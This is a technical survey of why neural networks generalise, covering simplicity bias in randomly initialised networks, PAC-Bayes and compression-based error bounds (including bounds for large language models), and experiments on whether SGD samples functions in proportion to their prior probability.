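This definition does not refer to the length of a program. In the table above, copying one bit has the highest possible ratio, slightly above the 99% of a typical random function, because flipping that bit always changes the output. The ratio can also be zero when the shortest program is long. Suppose any two of the 1,000 photographs differ by more than 2*r* in at least one pixel. One can then label them by coin toss and choose a function that keeps each label fixed throughout the region around its photograph. No photograph is critical, yet describing the labels takes about 1,000 bits.

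The photograph experiment is therefore evidence that random networks favour labellings that are stable under small changes to the input. Part of the correlation may simply come from lopsided labellings, because if a network gives nearly all photographs the same label, few of them are likely to lie near a boundary. Mingard and colleagues drew the parameters of a four-layer convolutional network 100,000 times, recorded its labels for 100 images, and found that very lopsided labellings were common.

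### Equal shares for every number of 1s

Mingard and colleagues also proved that one very simple network has such a preference. Their main theorem concerns a perceptron with *n* input bits and no added constant (the constant is usually called a bias term). It returns 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. Let T be the number of inputs for which it returns 1. If changing the sign of any weight leaves the probability distribution of the weights unchanged, as with a normal distribution centred on zero, then

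P(T = *t*) = 2^(−*n*) for every *t* from 0 to 2^*n* − 1

The value 2^*n* is impossible because the input of all zeros always gives a sum of zero, so its output is 0.

The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and then their signs. There are 2^*n* equally likely ways to choose the signs, so it is enough to show that each choice gives a different T. For weights of sizes 1, 2 and 4, T always equals the total of the positive weights, which takes each value from 0 to 7 once across the eight choices of signs. For example, if the weights are 1, −2 and 4, the positive ones add up to 5, and five of the eight inputs have a positive sum.

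For other sizes, the proof matches each input with exactly one group of weights. The input for a group switches on the positive weights outside the group and the negative weights inside it. Its weighted sum is the total of all positive weights minus the combined size of the weights in the group, so it is positive exactly when the group's combined size is below the positive total. T is therefore the number of groups whose combined size is below that total. The positive weights themselves form one of the groups, so T is that group's position when all groups are ordered by combined size. With probability one, no two groups have the same combined size, so each choice of signs gives a different position.

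With seven inputs, the function that always returns 0 has a probability of 1/128, compared with 2^(−128) if all functions were equally likely. The seven functions that return 1 for a single input have a combined probability of 1/128. When the number of inputs for which a function returns 1 is close to half the total, the same probability is divided among far more functions. With five inputs, Mingard and colleagues found 370 functions that return 1 on exactly half of the inputs, so on average each is at least 370 times less likely than the constant function.

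Unlike the bound from algorithmic information theory, this theorem proves that a bias exists. It also links the bias to short formulas, since a function that returns 1 on only *t* inputs has a DNF with at most *nt* − 1 ANDs and ORs. But the theorem concerns only how many 1s the table contains, not where they are. For instance, the AND of three of the seven bits returns 1 on 16 inputs. So does the function that picks out the 16 code words of the Hamming code, which all differ from one another in at least three places. The two functions have the same entropy, but flipping a single input bit changes the output of the first in 11% of cases and the output of the second in 25%.

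Mingard and colleagues had to rely on sampling for functions with the same T. With seven inputs and T = 64, the seven most probable functions were those that copy a single input bit. These have very short programs, but they are also as smooth as an evenly split function can be, because none changes its output on fewer single-bit flips. The test therefore cannot distinguish a bias towards short programs from a bias towards smoothness. A perceptron also cannot produce parity or most other functions, since it can compute only about 8.4 billion of the 2^128 functions of seven bits.

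A further theorem shows that another ReLU layer never raises the average entropy of the outputs, for any set of inputs, in the limit of infinitely wide layers without added constants. It lowers the average if at least two inputs are not perfectly correlated. The same holds with added constants if their variance is large enough. As depth grows, the two constant functions take up almost all of the probability.

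Mingard and colleagues found one exception to the preference for low entropy. If the input bits are −1 and 1, a perceptron without an added constant gives opposite answers to opposite inputs, so it always gives each answer for half the inputs. The preference quickly returned when they added hidden layers.

### How many bits must change

De Palma and colleagues proved a different kind of result, about the Hamming distance between inputs, which is the number of bits in which they differ. They considered ReLU networks with any fixed number of hidden layers, normally distributed weights and constants, and *n* input bits written as −1 and 1. They treated the network as a Gaussian process, which is exact in the limit of infinitely wide layers. Their two theorems are:

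- For large *n* and any given input, the average Hamming distance to the nearest input with a different output is at least √(*n*/(2π ln *n*)).
- If one flips the bits of an input one at a time in random order, the average number of flips before the output changes is at least *t*₀*n*, where *t*₀ is a positive constant that does not depend on *n*.

For a function drawn uniformly from all functions of *n* bits, with *n* large, the corresponding averages are one and two.

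A rough argument explains both results. Let *s* be the typical size of the network's raw output, whose sign determines the label. Flipping one bit changes the raw output by a random amount, typically at most 2*s*/√*n*. Random flips partly cancel, so *h* of them typically change the output by at most 2*s*√(*h*/*n*). This reaches *s*, and could change the sign, after about *n*/4 flips. If the most damaging bit is chosen each time, about √(*n*/(8 ln *n*)) flips are enough, because the largest of *n* such random changes is about √(2 ln *n*) times the typical one. The full proof replaces the factor 1/√8 (0.354) with 1/√(2π) (0.399).

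De Palma and colleagues tested the predictions on random networks with two hidden layers, each as wide as the input. The measured factor for the distance to the nearest input with a different output was 0.405. When input bits were flipped at random, the output changed after about *n*/3 flips on average. For *n* = 784, the number of pixels in a small image of a digit, changing the output takes about 260 random flips, but only four or five well-chosen ones.

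The theorems are about large *n*, and the agreement began at around 100 bits. For the seven-bit network of Valle Pérez and colleagues, the first formula gives 0.76, which is uninformative because the distance is always at least one. Even at 100 bits, an exhaustive search found that 38% of randomly chosen inputs had at least one bit that changed the output when flipped.

De Palma and colleagues also trained 400 networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using black-and-white images of 784 pixels. For random strings of bits, the average number of flips needed to change a trained network's output was still close to 4.33, the formula's prediction for an untrained network. Real images needed more flips. In a related test with 20 networks, the average was 10.47 flips for test images the networks classified correctly and 2.30 for those they misclassified. Training can therefore change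 these distances. De Palma and colleagues point out that a network that has learned to return the last bit of its input is always one flip from a different output.

Both theorems concern insensitivity to changes in the input, and parity is as sensitive as a function can be. De Palma and colleagues conclude that a random network computes parity with a probability exponentially small in *n*. Under the universal prior, parity's probability shrinks no faster than about 1/*n*², because a program for parity needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number *n*, which takes roughly 2 log2 *n* bits to write in a form that marks its own end. For long inputs, a wide random ReLU network therefore gives parity far less probability than the universal prior does.

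## From a prior over functions to a bound on error, 1998 to 2026

An uneven prior helps a network predict only if it favours functions that match the data. PAC-Bayes theory makes this precise by bounding the expected error of a learner that picks among the functions fitting the training set in proportion to their prior probability. The bound depends on P(U), the total prior probability of those functions. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", because the guarantee fails for a small share of possible training sets. David McAllester proved the first such theorems in 1998. According to *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020), he drew on a 1997 analysis by John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson, which gave stronger guarantees when a larger ball of parameter settings had zero training error.

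### From one function to all that fit

A function that mislabels a share ε of all inputs has a (1 − ε)^*m* chance of labelling all *m* random training examples correctly. For an error of 10% and 100 examples, that is about one in 38,000. A single bad function is unlikely to fit all the examples, but a large network can express so many functions that some bad ones will. McAllester proposed weighting the functions by a prior fixed before anyone sees the data.

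When the learner fits every example, a short calculation gives the guarantee. Give each function a score of 0 if it does not fit the training set and 1/(1 − ε)^*m* if it does, where ε is that function's own error. Since the function fits with probability (1 − ε)^*m*, its average score over all possible training sets is 1. If we now average the scores of all functions, weighted by the prior, the result also has an average of 1 over training sets. A quantity that is never negative and has an average of 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. So, for all but a share δ of training sets,

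sum over *f* in U of P(*f*)/(1 − ε(*f*))^*m* ≤ 1/δ

Dividing both sides by P(U) turns the left side into an average over the posterior. That average is at least as large as 1/(1 − ε)^*m* with the posterior's average error in place of ε, because the curve bends upwards. Taking logarithms gives

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(1/δ))/*m*

The standard theorem is slightly weaker here because it also covers learners that make training errors or choose functions in other proportions. In the version that John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved in 2001, a learner that draws functions from a distribution Q pays a penalty of KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q(*f*)/P(*f*)) over its draws. For the posterior, Q(*f*)/P(*f*) equals 1/P(U) for every fitting function, so the penalty is ln(1/P(U)). Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore use the form

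−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2*m*/δ))/(*m* − 1)

where ε is the expected error, *m* the number of training examples and δ the allowed chance of failure.

### Two training sets of 10,000 examples

For *m* = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(2*m*/δ) is 12.9. If ln(1/P(U)) is 2,000, the right side is 2,012.9/9,999, or 0.201, and the expected error is at most 1 − e^(−0.201), about 18%.

In this case P(U) is only about 10^(−869), but there are 2^10,000, or about 10^3010, ways to assign two labels to 10,000 examples. The probability per label is more informative. An average probability of 82% for each correct label, multiplied over 10,000 labels, gives about 10^(−869). The bound on the error is close to the remaining 18%.

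If the labels are random and P(U) is 2^(−10,000), then ln(1/P(U)) is 6,931, the right side is 0.6945, and the bound is 50%, which is chance. No prior can do much better on random labels. The probabilities of the 2^10,000 labellings add up to 1, so their average is 2^(−10,000), and at most one labelling in a thousand can have more than a thousand times that probability. Even a thousandfold increase in P(U) would lower the bound by less than 0.05 percentage points.

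The same network can thus have a strong guarantee on real labels and none on random ones, whereas a guarantee based only on capacity must be the same for both.

### The assumption about training

The theorem applies to a learner that samples from the posterior, as guess and check does. To apply it to ordinary training, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed informally that SGD "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly", so that it finds each function that fits the training data with probability roughly proportional to that function's prior probability. Later experiments testing this assumption have had mixed results.

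Valle-Pérez and Louis made the guarantee less dependent on it. The 2018 bound limits the average error over the posterior, whereas their 2020 version limits the error of a single function drawn from it, with a chance γ that the draw is a bad one. The right side becomes

(ln(1/P(U)) + ln *m* + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ))/(*m* − 1)

With γ = 0.01, the bound in the first example rises only from 18.2% to 18.3% and holds for at least 99% of the posterior. They concluded that SGD may not need to follow the posterior very closely for the bound to be useful.

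The bound can also tolerate large deviations from posterior sampling. Suppose training finds some functions up to 10^43 times as often as posterior sampling would. Setting γ to 10^(−45) keeps the chance of a bad draw at or below 1%, and the bound is still only about 19%. But the theorem does not limit how far SGD can deviate, and an algorithm that deliberately searched for the worst function that fits the training data would find it, however rare it was.

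### Estimating a probability too small to sample

A probability of 10^(−869) is too small to estimate by drawing random networks, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used the same Gaussian process approximation as in their photograph experiment. In this approximation, the raw outputs on *m* inputs have a joint normal distribution. It is completely determined by an *m* × *m* matrix, K, which records how strongly the raw outputs for each pair of inputs vary together. The probability density of a list of raw outputs *y* is proportional to exp(−½ *y*ᵀK⁻¹*y*), and P(U) is the probability that every raw output has the sign that matches its label.

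For two inputs on which a random network's raw outputs have correlation ρ, the probability of getting the same label is exactly 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. This is 50% for uncorrelated outputs and 86% for a correlation of 0.9. A labelling therefore tends to be more probable if it gives the same label to inputs with highly correlated outputs.

There is no such formula for thousands of inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues used expectation propagation, a method that replaces each requirement on a sign with a bell curve and adjusts the curves in turn until they are consistent. On ten images of digits, its estimates of the probabilities correlated with the frequencies from direct sampling but seemed too high, which would make the bound too low. On 1,000 inputs, the logarithm of its estimate differed by less than about 10% from that of a cruder method. An error of this size would have little effect on the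 bound. If ln(1/P(U)) in the first example were 2,200 instead of 2,000, the bound would be 20% instead of 18%.

### Bounds and true errors

Valle Pérez and colleagues computed the bound for three sets of images: MNIST (handwritten digits), fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR10. They gave the first five of the ten classes in each set one label and the other five a second label. They then trained a four-layer convolutional network and a fully connected network with one hidden layer on 10,000 images. The table gives percentages.

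| Network | MNIST: error | MNIST: bound | Fashion-MNIST: error | Fashion-MNIST: bound | CIFAR10: error | CIFAR10: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2.3 | 13.4 | 7.1 | 17.5 | 32.0 | 48.5 |
| Fully connected | 3.1 | 16.9 | 7.0 | 18.8 | 34.1 | 51.8 |

The bounds rank the three datasets correctly by difficulty. On MNIST they are well below the error expected by chance, though five to six times the true error. On CIFAR10 they guarantee almost nothing, even though the trained networks label two thirds of new images correctly. The bounds imply that ln(1/P(U)) for CIFAR10 was about 6,600 for the convolutional network and 7,300 for the fully connected one, compared with 6,931 under a uniform prior. The estimated prior of the fully connected network thus gave the real labels less probability than a uniform prior. This estimate must therefore miss some source of the network's success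 on CIFAR10.

As Valle Pérez and colleagues randomized more of the labels, the true error and the bound both rose, and P(U) fell by many orders of magnitude.

Most, but not all, of these trends held for different variances of the random weights. With a variance of 1, the fully connected network's bound was higher for MNIST than for fashion-MNIST, the reverse of the order of the actual errors. They also found that the variance of the weights after training was about ten times smaller than the values they had used. With the measured variances, the bound was above 50% even for uncorrupted labels. They suggested that SGD might have a better bias than the prior alone, perhaps because it tends towards flat regions, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss.

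### Data size and architecture

Valle-Pérez and Louis tested the bound on 19 architectures and five sets of images, in more than 1,000 experiments. A trained network's test error usually falls roughly as *m*^(−α), where *m* is the number of training examples and the exponent α depends mainly on the data. The bound fell with a similar exponent, although its absolute values were often inaccurate.

They also proved why one should expect this, assuming that the learner samples from the posterior and that its error follows a power law in *m* with an exponent α between 0 and 1. P(U) is the probability of getting the first label right, times the probability of getting the second right given the first, and so on. ln(1/P(U)) is therefore the sum of the posterior's log losses on each new label as the training set grew. When errors are small and not concentrated on a few inputs, ln(1/P(U))/*m* is close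 to the average of all the earlier error rates. Under the power law, that average is 1/(1 − α) times the current error, so with α = 0.5 the bound settles at about twice the true error.

The bound also reflected some effects of architecture. Many image networks use pooling, which merges neighbouring values by taking their average or maximum. On 1,000 images of handwritten Japanese characters, the bound correctly predicted that average pooling would give the lowest error, followed by maximum pooling and then no pooling. It closely followed the effect of adding layers to a convolutional network trained on MNIST. Among larger modern architectures, it correlated with test error, but the differences between architectures were small.

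The estimate assumes infinite width and involves no training, so it cannot show the effect of a layer's width or of the optimiser. The computation required also grows with the cube of the number of examples, and Valle-Pérez and Louis put the practical limit at about 100,000 examples.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that the bound is more reliable than measures computed from trained weights because it ignores the optimiser. One of these measures is the path norm, which measures the size of the weights along all routes through the network. For a 50-layer network trained on images of clothing, the path norm was about 10^5 with one optimiser on small training sets and near 10^(−1) with another, though test error hardly changed. But the Gaussian process estimate cannot capture feature learning, the way training adapts a network's hidden layers to the data. Zhang and Louis recommend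 using the bound to calibrate other measures and say it should not be treated as infallible.

### Why a good bound does not require simple functions

A low bound shows that the prior put enough probability on functions that fit the data, but not that those functions are simple, in either sense of the word. If we pick half of all possible inputs at random, and flip both the correct labels and the output of every random network on those inputs, every function that fitted the training set still fits it with the same probability. P(U), the bound and the true error are therefore unchanged. But the favoured functions now have no short programs, and their outputs often differ between neighbouring inputs.

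Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, proves that efficient learning requires a prior over functions that follows Zipf's law. A flatter prior guarantees some error, and a steeper one underfits many targets. However, Zipf's law describes only how fast the probabilities fall from one rank to the next, not which functions have the highest ranks.

Evidence that real networks favour simple functions has to come from other sources, such as the sampling experiments. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a related objection, that no theorem links the simplicity of an individual model to good generalisation.

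In the Gaussian process estimate used to calculate these bounds, the inputs affect P(U) only through the matrix of their pairwise similarities. A high estimate therefore shows that the labels fit those similarities well, which suggests the reading of simplicity as smoothness more than the reading of it as a short program.

### Compressing the trained network

A second kind of guarantee starts from code lengths. One trains a network, compresses it into a file of L bits using a scheme fixed in advance, and gives the resulting function a prior probability of about 2^(−L). With probability at least 1 − δ,

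error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2*m*))

*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) starts from the universal prior, 2^(−K). K is uncomputable, but the length of any compressed file gives an upper limit on it, taking the decompression program as given. A file that is longer than necessary only weakens the guarantee, whereas a poor estimate of complexity can make the simplicity bias bound wrong.

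The two kinds of bound use different priors. P(U) comes from the random network itself, so a low bound reflects a property of the architecture before training. In a compression bound, the prior comes from a file format that researchers chose. The guarantee holds for the compressed network however training found it, so it needs no assumption about SGD. But it does not cover the original, uncompressed network or explain why training found a compressible one. The file also has to specify one function exactly, while P(U) adds up the probability of every function that fits the training data.

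*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave the first nontrivial compression-based guarantees at a practical scale, though they were far from tight. It bounded the error at 46% on MNIST and 96.5% on ImageNet, where guessing among the thousand categories gives 99.9%.

Lotfi and colleagues compressed much further by restricting training from the start. They drew the starting parameters at random and let training move them only along *d* random directions, where *d* is far smaller than the number of parameters. A random number generator can reproduce the starting point and the directions, so the file records only *d* numbers. They rounded each of these to one of a few learned levels and gave the common levels shorter codes. More directions improve the fit but lengthen the file, so they chose the *d* that gave the best bound and recorded that choice in a few extra bits.

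For MNIST, the best file was 0.38 kilobytes, compared with 6.23 in the earlier work, and the error bound was 11.6%. The bounds were 32.8% for fashion-MNIST, 58.2% for CIFAR-10 and 93.5% for ImageNet. These aren't directly comparable with the table above, because Lotfi and colleagues used all ten classes of the first three datasets, where guessing gives an error of 90%.

When they shuffled the labels, the bound was 100% for every number of directions, because any file that could fit the labels was larger than the training data. On normal images, convolutional networks were more compressible than fully connected networks of the same size, but shuffling the pixels of each image reversed this. Replacing SGD with gradient steps computed on the whole training set hardly changed the bound. On MNIST it was 11.55% with SGD and 11.20% without it, so random variation between batches does not explain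 why these networks are compressible.

Training on part of the data first and using the result as the prior can give much lower bounds. For CIFAR-10, this reduced the bound on error from 58.2% to 16.6%. Lotfi and colleagues consider such bounds uninformative, because nearly all the learning happens while the prior is being made, a stage the theorem does not explain. Testing the first network on the remaining data gives a guarantee about as good.

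Zhang and Louis make a strong case against reading the 2022 bounds as an explanation. They separated the bounds' two terms and found that the compressed network's training error was large and grew with the size of the training set, although the original networks fit their data almost perfectly. The complexity term hardly changed with the amount of data on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. In their view, these bounds mostly measure the quality of the compression. Lotfi and colleagues noted that their bounds favoured smaller networks, although larger ones usually predict better.

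### Language models

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so the loss can be arbitrarily large. The bounds require a loss with a maximum, so researchers limit it by mixing the model's predictions with a small uniform probability for every token. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) credits SubLoRA, a 2024 method, with extending compression bounds to such losses. SubLoRA combines random directions with a compact way of updating large weight matrices.

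Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, point out that the earlier bounds were trivial for models with billions of parameters and applied to compressed models that wrote poor text. Those bounds treated each document as one example, because the tokens within a document depend on each other. The 2024 paper instead counts each token as an example, using martingale theory, which covers sums of dependent terms as long as each term has an expected value of zero given the earlier ones. The gap between a token's loss and its expected loss, given the preceding text, has this property. The bound divides by the number of examples, and there are far more tokens than documents, so milder compression was enough. The resulting bounds were nontrivial for models of up to 70 billion parameters (LLaMA2-70B).

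*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) considers models trained with the best balance between model size and data for a given amount of computation, which is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Its bound on the loss has the form

expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C

where V is the number of possible tokens, Σ reflects how much the loss varies between tokens, and C is essentially the file size in bits, multiplied by ln 2 and divided by the number of training tokens. Suppose a model has about 50,000 possible tokens and the file stores each parameter in four bits. C is then 4 × 0.693/20, or 0.14, and the two penalty terms add at least 2.0 to the loss. At one bit per parameter, they add at least 0.64. If the number of bits per parameter stays fixed, C does not shrink as the model grows, because the data grow in proportion. For the penalty to vanish, the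 file must grow more slowly than the model.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a code that does. It stores the information needed to repeat the training of a "student" model, rather than the model's parameters. At each step, the student generates candidate batches of text using a random number generator that anyone can rerun. A "teacher" model, which learns from real data, picks one so that the chosen batch looks like a sample from the teacher. The student trains on that batch, and the file records only its number in the list. If the two models match, the first candidate is suitable and the record takes almost no bits. Otherwise, it takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, the same measure of disagreement as in the PAC-Bayes theorem.

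For compute-optimal models, the code used roughly one bit per parameter, and fewer as the models grew. The resulting bounds, for models of up to about a billion parameters, were the tightest so far and improved with scale. They were tighter even than bounds that assume a hypothetical four-bit compression with no loss of accuracy. Larger models needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, whereas the 2022 bounds favoured small networks. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, as one would expect if the model had begun to memorise.

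The guarantee applies to the student, not the teacher. The code is also mainly a way of measuring compressibility. Finding the right candidates would take far too long, so Qiu and colleagues calculate the length of the file without producing it.

These results concern description length, so they bear more directly on the short-program reading of "simple" than P(U) does. But at one bit per parameter, the file for a billion-parameter model is still about 125 megabytes, and decoding it means repeating the student's training. Such a file could describe a compact general algorithm plus many facts, or a huge collection of separate regularities with no general algorithm, and we can't tell which from its length alone.

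## Whether training follows the prior, 2020 to 2026

To apply the PAC-Bayes bound to ordinary training, Valle-Pérez and colleagues had to assume that SGD roughly follows the posterior. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by training the same network up to a million times and counting how often it learned each function. They concluded that the prior largely determines which functions SGD finds, and that SGD's own biases have a smaller effect. Later experiments that sampled random networks more directly gave conflicting results, which depend on the amount of training data and perhaps also on what counts as fitting it.

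### A million training runs

Mingard and colleagues identified each function by the labels it gives to a fixed test set of 100 images. That leaves 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, different functions that fit the training data. In the main experiment, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images from MNIST.

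For SGD, they drew random starting parameters, trained the network until it first labelled every training image correctly, and recorded the labels it gave to 100 test images. They repeated this a million times. A function's SGD probability is the share of runs that produced it.

Guess and check could not fit 10,000 images, so they estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process. They represented the two labels as −1 and 1 and penalised the squared distance between these targets and the raw outputs, which gives the posterior an exact formula. They then drew a million samples from the posterior and converted each raw output into a label by its sign.

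The two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although these functions were many orders of magnitude more probable than the average of 10^(−30). The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 functions found in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. Only about one in 8 × 10^24 of the functions that fit the training set makes three mistakes or fewer on the 100 test images, so both methods strongly favour the same tiny minority.

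The match is less remarkable than the number of functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues also found that some test images were much harder than others, and that mistakes on different images were nearly independent. The probability of a function is therefore roughly the product of 100 probabilities, one for each image. Agreement between the two methods mostly means that the same images are hard for both, which might be true of two good classifiers for reasons that have little to do with a shared prior.

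However, similar test errors do not guarantee such a match. The neural tangent kernel describes gradient descent with infinitely small steps in an infinitely wide network. Its average error was 1.69%, between the other two, yet about a third of the SGD runs produced functions that it never did.

The correlation between SGD and the posterior also held for clothing images with a convolutional network, for film reviews with a recurrent network (which reads a text word by word), and for a small set of measurements of the ionosphere. It held for four common variants of SGD. When Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling to the convolutional network, the best function they found became more probable under both SGD and the posterior, and test error after training fell from 2.25% to 1.96%. One would expect this if a better architecture helps by improving the prior.

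### Where training and sampling diverged

The training settings also affected the error. With Adam, a variant of SGD, the error on MNIST was 1.13% with batches of 32 images and 2.67% with batches of 512. Taking steps four times as large reduced the error for batches of 512 to 2.14%. The prior was the same in every case, so it can't explain these differences. They are large by engineering standards but small compared with the gap between any of these errors and the 50% expected from guessing.

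SGD and the Bayesian samples differed much more when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. The error was 13.4% for SGD and 5.80% for the Bayesian samples. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the SGD probability. SGD found the functions with high posterior probability, but also many that hardly ever appeared in the Bayesian samples.

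Their explanation compares the volume of parameter settings that compute a function, which fixes its posterior probability, with the size of the function's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training ends in that function. If two functions' volumes differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, their basins will probably differ in the same direction, whatever the details of the optimiser. Those details can dominate when the volumes are closer together. Randomised labels make the posterior flatter, and the match between the posterior and the results of training weakens. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images made the match closer. The argument is heuristic, as they acknowledge, and gives no reason to expect agreement for an arbitrary learner.

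The posterior in the main experiment also differs somewhat from the one in the PAC-Bayes bound. Guess and check accepts a network whose raw output for a training image is barely on the correct side of zero. The Gaussian process with squared loss requires outputs close to −1 or 1, so it almost entirely excludes such networks. Mingard and colleagues also ran comparisons with a posterior that depends only on the labels, using expectation propagation. The correlation remained strong but followed the line of equality less closely, which they attributed to errors in the approximation.

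Another limitation is that the estimate assumes infinite width. It therefore misses feature learning, as Zhang and Louis have since acknowledged. A network can separate even from odd digits well without feature learning, but on harder images the omission may partly explain why the estimate gave almost no guarantee for CIFAR10. The experiments therefore support the claim for tasks on which a network with random hidden features already does well, but provide much less evidence for other tasks.

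### Guessing with 16 images

Guess and check avoids both approximations, because it uses networks of finite width and requires only that they label the training data correctly. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested it and another gradient-free method on small training sets. Both reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. They proposed the volume hypothesis as the explanation. It holds that most of the volume of parameter settings that fit the training data is filled by settings that also predict well, so almost any method of finding a fit will find a good one.

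Guessing is practical only for small training sets. A function drawn uniformly fits *n* two-class labels with probability 2^(−*n*), and although random networks can do better, the number of guesses needed still grows exponentially with *n*. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, stopped at 32 examples from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR10. They repeated the comparison with LeNet, a small convolutional network, collecting 2,000 networks per method that correctly labelled 16 images as either 0 or 7.

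| Starting weights | SGD: test accuracy | Guess and check: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −1 and 1, as in the 2023 experiments | 83.6% | 82.8% |
| Scaled to the size of each layer, as is standard | 96.3% | about the same as above |

The scale of the weights does not affect guessing, because multiplying all the weights in one layer of this ReLU network by a positive number multiplies its raw outputs by the same number without changing the labels. But scale matters a great deal for SGD. Large weights give large raw outputs, so as soon as the training labels are right, the loss is close to zero and the gradients almost vanish. Training then stalls while the decision boundary is still close to the training images. Guessing and SGD appeared to tie because SGD had in effect stopped early.

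Peleg and Hein also used SGD to further train networks found by guess and check, and test accuracy rose in almost every case. At this training set size, the functions that predict best therefore fill only a small part of the parameter volume that fits the training data, contrary to the volume hypothesis, but SGD still reaches them.

The dispute over width is about how to normalise the loss. Scaling up the weights of a network that fits its data can make its loss as small as one likes, so a fair comparison of losses has to cancel the scale. Chiang and colleagues divided the raw output by the product of the sizes of the layers' weights, and found that guessing improved with width among networks with similar normalised losses. Peleg and Hein objected that this product is only loosely related to the function and changes with width for other reasons. They divided instead by the steepest slope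 of the output with respect to the input, measured at the training and test images, and found that guessing got worse with width at a given normalised loss.

Because the choice of normalisation can reverse the answer, they based their main conclusions on plain test accuracy. Widening the network improved SGD's accuracy in all three architectures they tested, but barely changed the accuracy of guess and check or the probability that a random network fits the data. Adding layers lowered the accuracy of guess and check, and either lowered SGD's accuracy or failed to improve it. They attributed the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, but did not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

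Wider networks trained with SGD also had larger margins, meaning that the training images lay farther from the decision boundary. With guessing, the margins increased only slightly. SGD thus added a preference for smoothness to the prior in these experiments, and nothing in the results suggests that it added a preference for shorter programs.

### Typical networks and high entropy

Physicists have methods for measuring volumes far too small to find by guessing, and they call the logarithm of such a volume its entropy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied one of these methods to a small fully connected network that classified points on a spiral. Typical networks with no training error had very high test accuracy. This accuracy rose with depth, which it did not do in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

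In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used molecular dynamics, a technique for simulating the motion of particles, to estimate how the volume of parameter space is distributed over combinations of training loss and test performance in several tasks. At low training loss, the networks in most of the volume typically performed at least as well on test data as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD. The advantage over SGD was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it had disappeared at a width of 1,000 units.

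*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) extended the comparison to modular arithmetic, which is arithmetic with remainders. After networks had learned the task, they also had to memorise some noisy data. Networks sampled by entropy kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, another variant of SGD, dropped to about 75%. This task is unusual in the debate because smoothness in the numbers themselves helps little. In modular addition, for example, raising either number by one always changes the answer.

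These results seem to contradict the experiments with 16 images. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Ari Pakman, Lior Kreimer and Yakir Berchenko suggested that the amount of data explains the difference, and set out to measure what happens with intermediate amounts.

### Counting networks with the Wang-Landau method

Pakman and colleagues used networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1. With N weights there are 2^N possible networks, so a volume in weight space is the number of networks it contains. The base model had one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights. A "deeper" model had a second convolutional layer, and a "wider" one had twice as many hidden units in its fully connected part. All three sorted images from MNIST or fashion-MNIST into ten classes.

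Let *g*(A, Q) be the number of networks that label A training images correctly and have test accuracy Q. The aim is to find the value of Q with the most networks among those that label all the training images correctly. Counting 2^75,958 networks is impossible, and a random walk through them would practically never reach a network that fits the data. The Wang-Landau method, which Wang and Landau introduced in 2001, steers the walk towards rare combinations while it learns how rare they are. It starts by setting every estimate of *g* to 1 and then repeats these steps:

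1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically three to nine here, and calculate the accuracies of the new network.
2. Move to the new network with probability *g*(old)/*g*(new), according to the current estimates, or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise stay put.
3. Multiply the estimate of *g* for the current pair of accuracies by a factor *c*, which starts at *e* (about 2.718), and add one to the number of visits to that pair.
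4. Once the visits are nearly even, for example when the least visited pair has at least 80% of the average, set the visit counts to zero and replace *c* with its square root.

Suppose one pair of accuracies contains a thousand times as many networks as its neighbour. Random flips lead into it far more often, but each visit raises its estimate, which makes the next move into it less likely. Visits even out only when its estimate is about a thousand times the neighbour's, so the estimates are then proportional to the true counts. A large *c* gives rough estimates quickly, and smaller values refine them. Pakman and colleagues stopped when ln *c* had fallen from 1 to 2^(−17), which takes 17 square roots.

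To save time, they restricted the walk to networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a ten-percentage-point range around the peak. They also divided this range into overlapping parts, ran one walk in each, occasionally swapped networks between neighbouring walks, and joined the resulting curves. Even so, the longest run took 645 hours and nearly a billion steps per walk.

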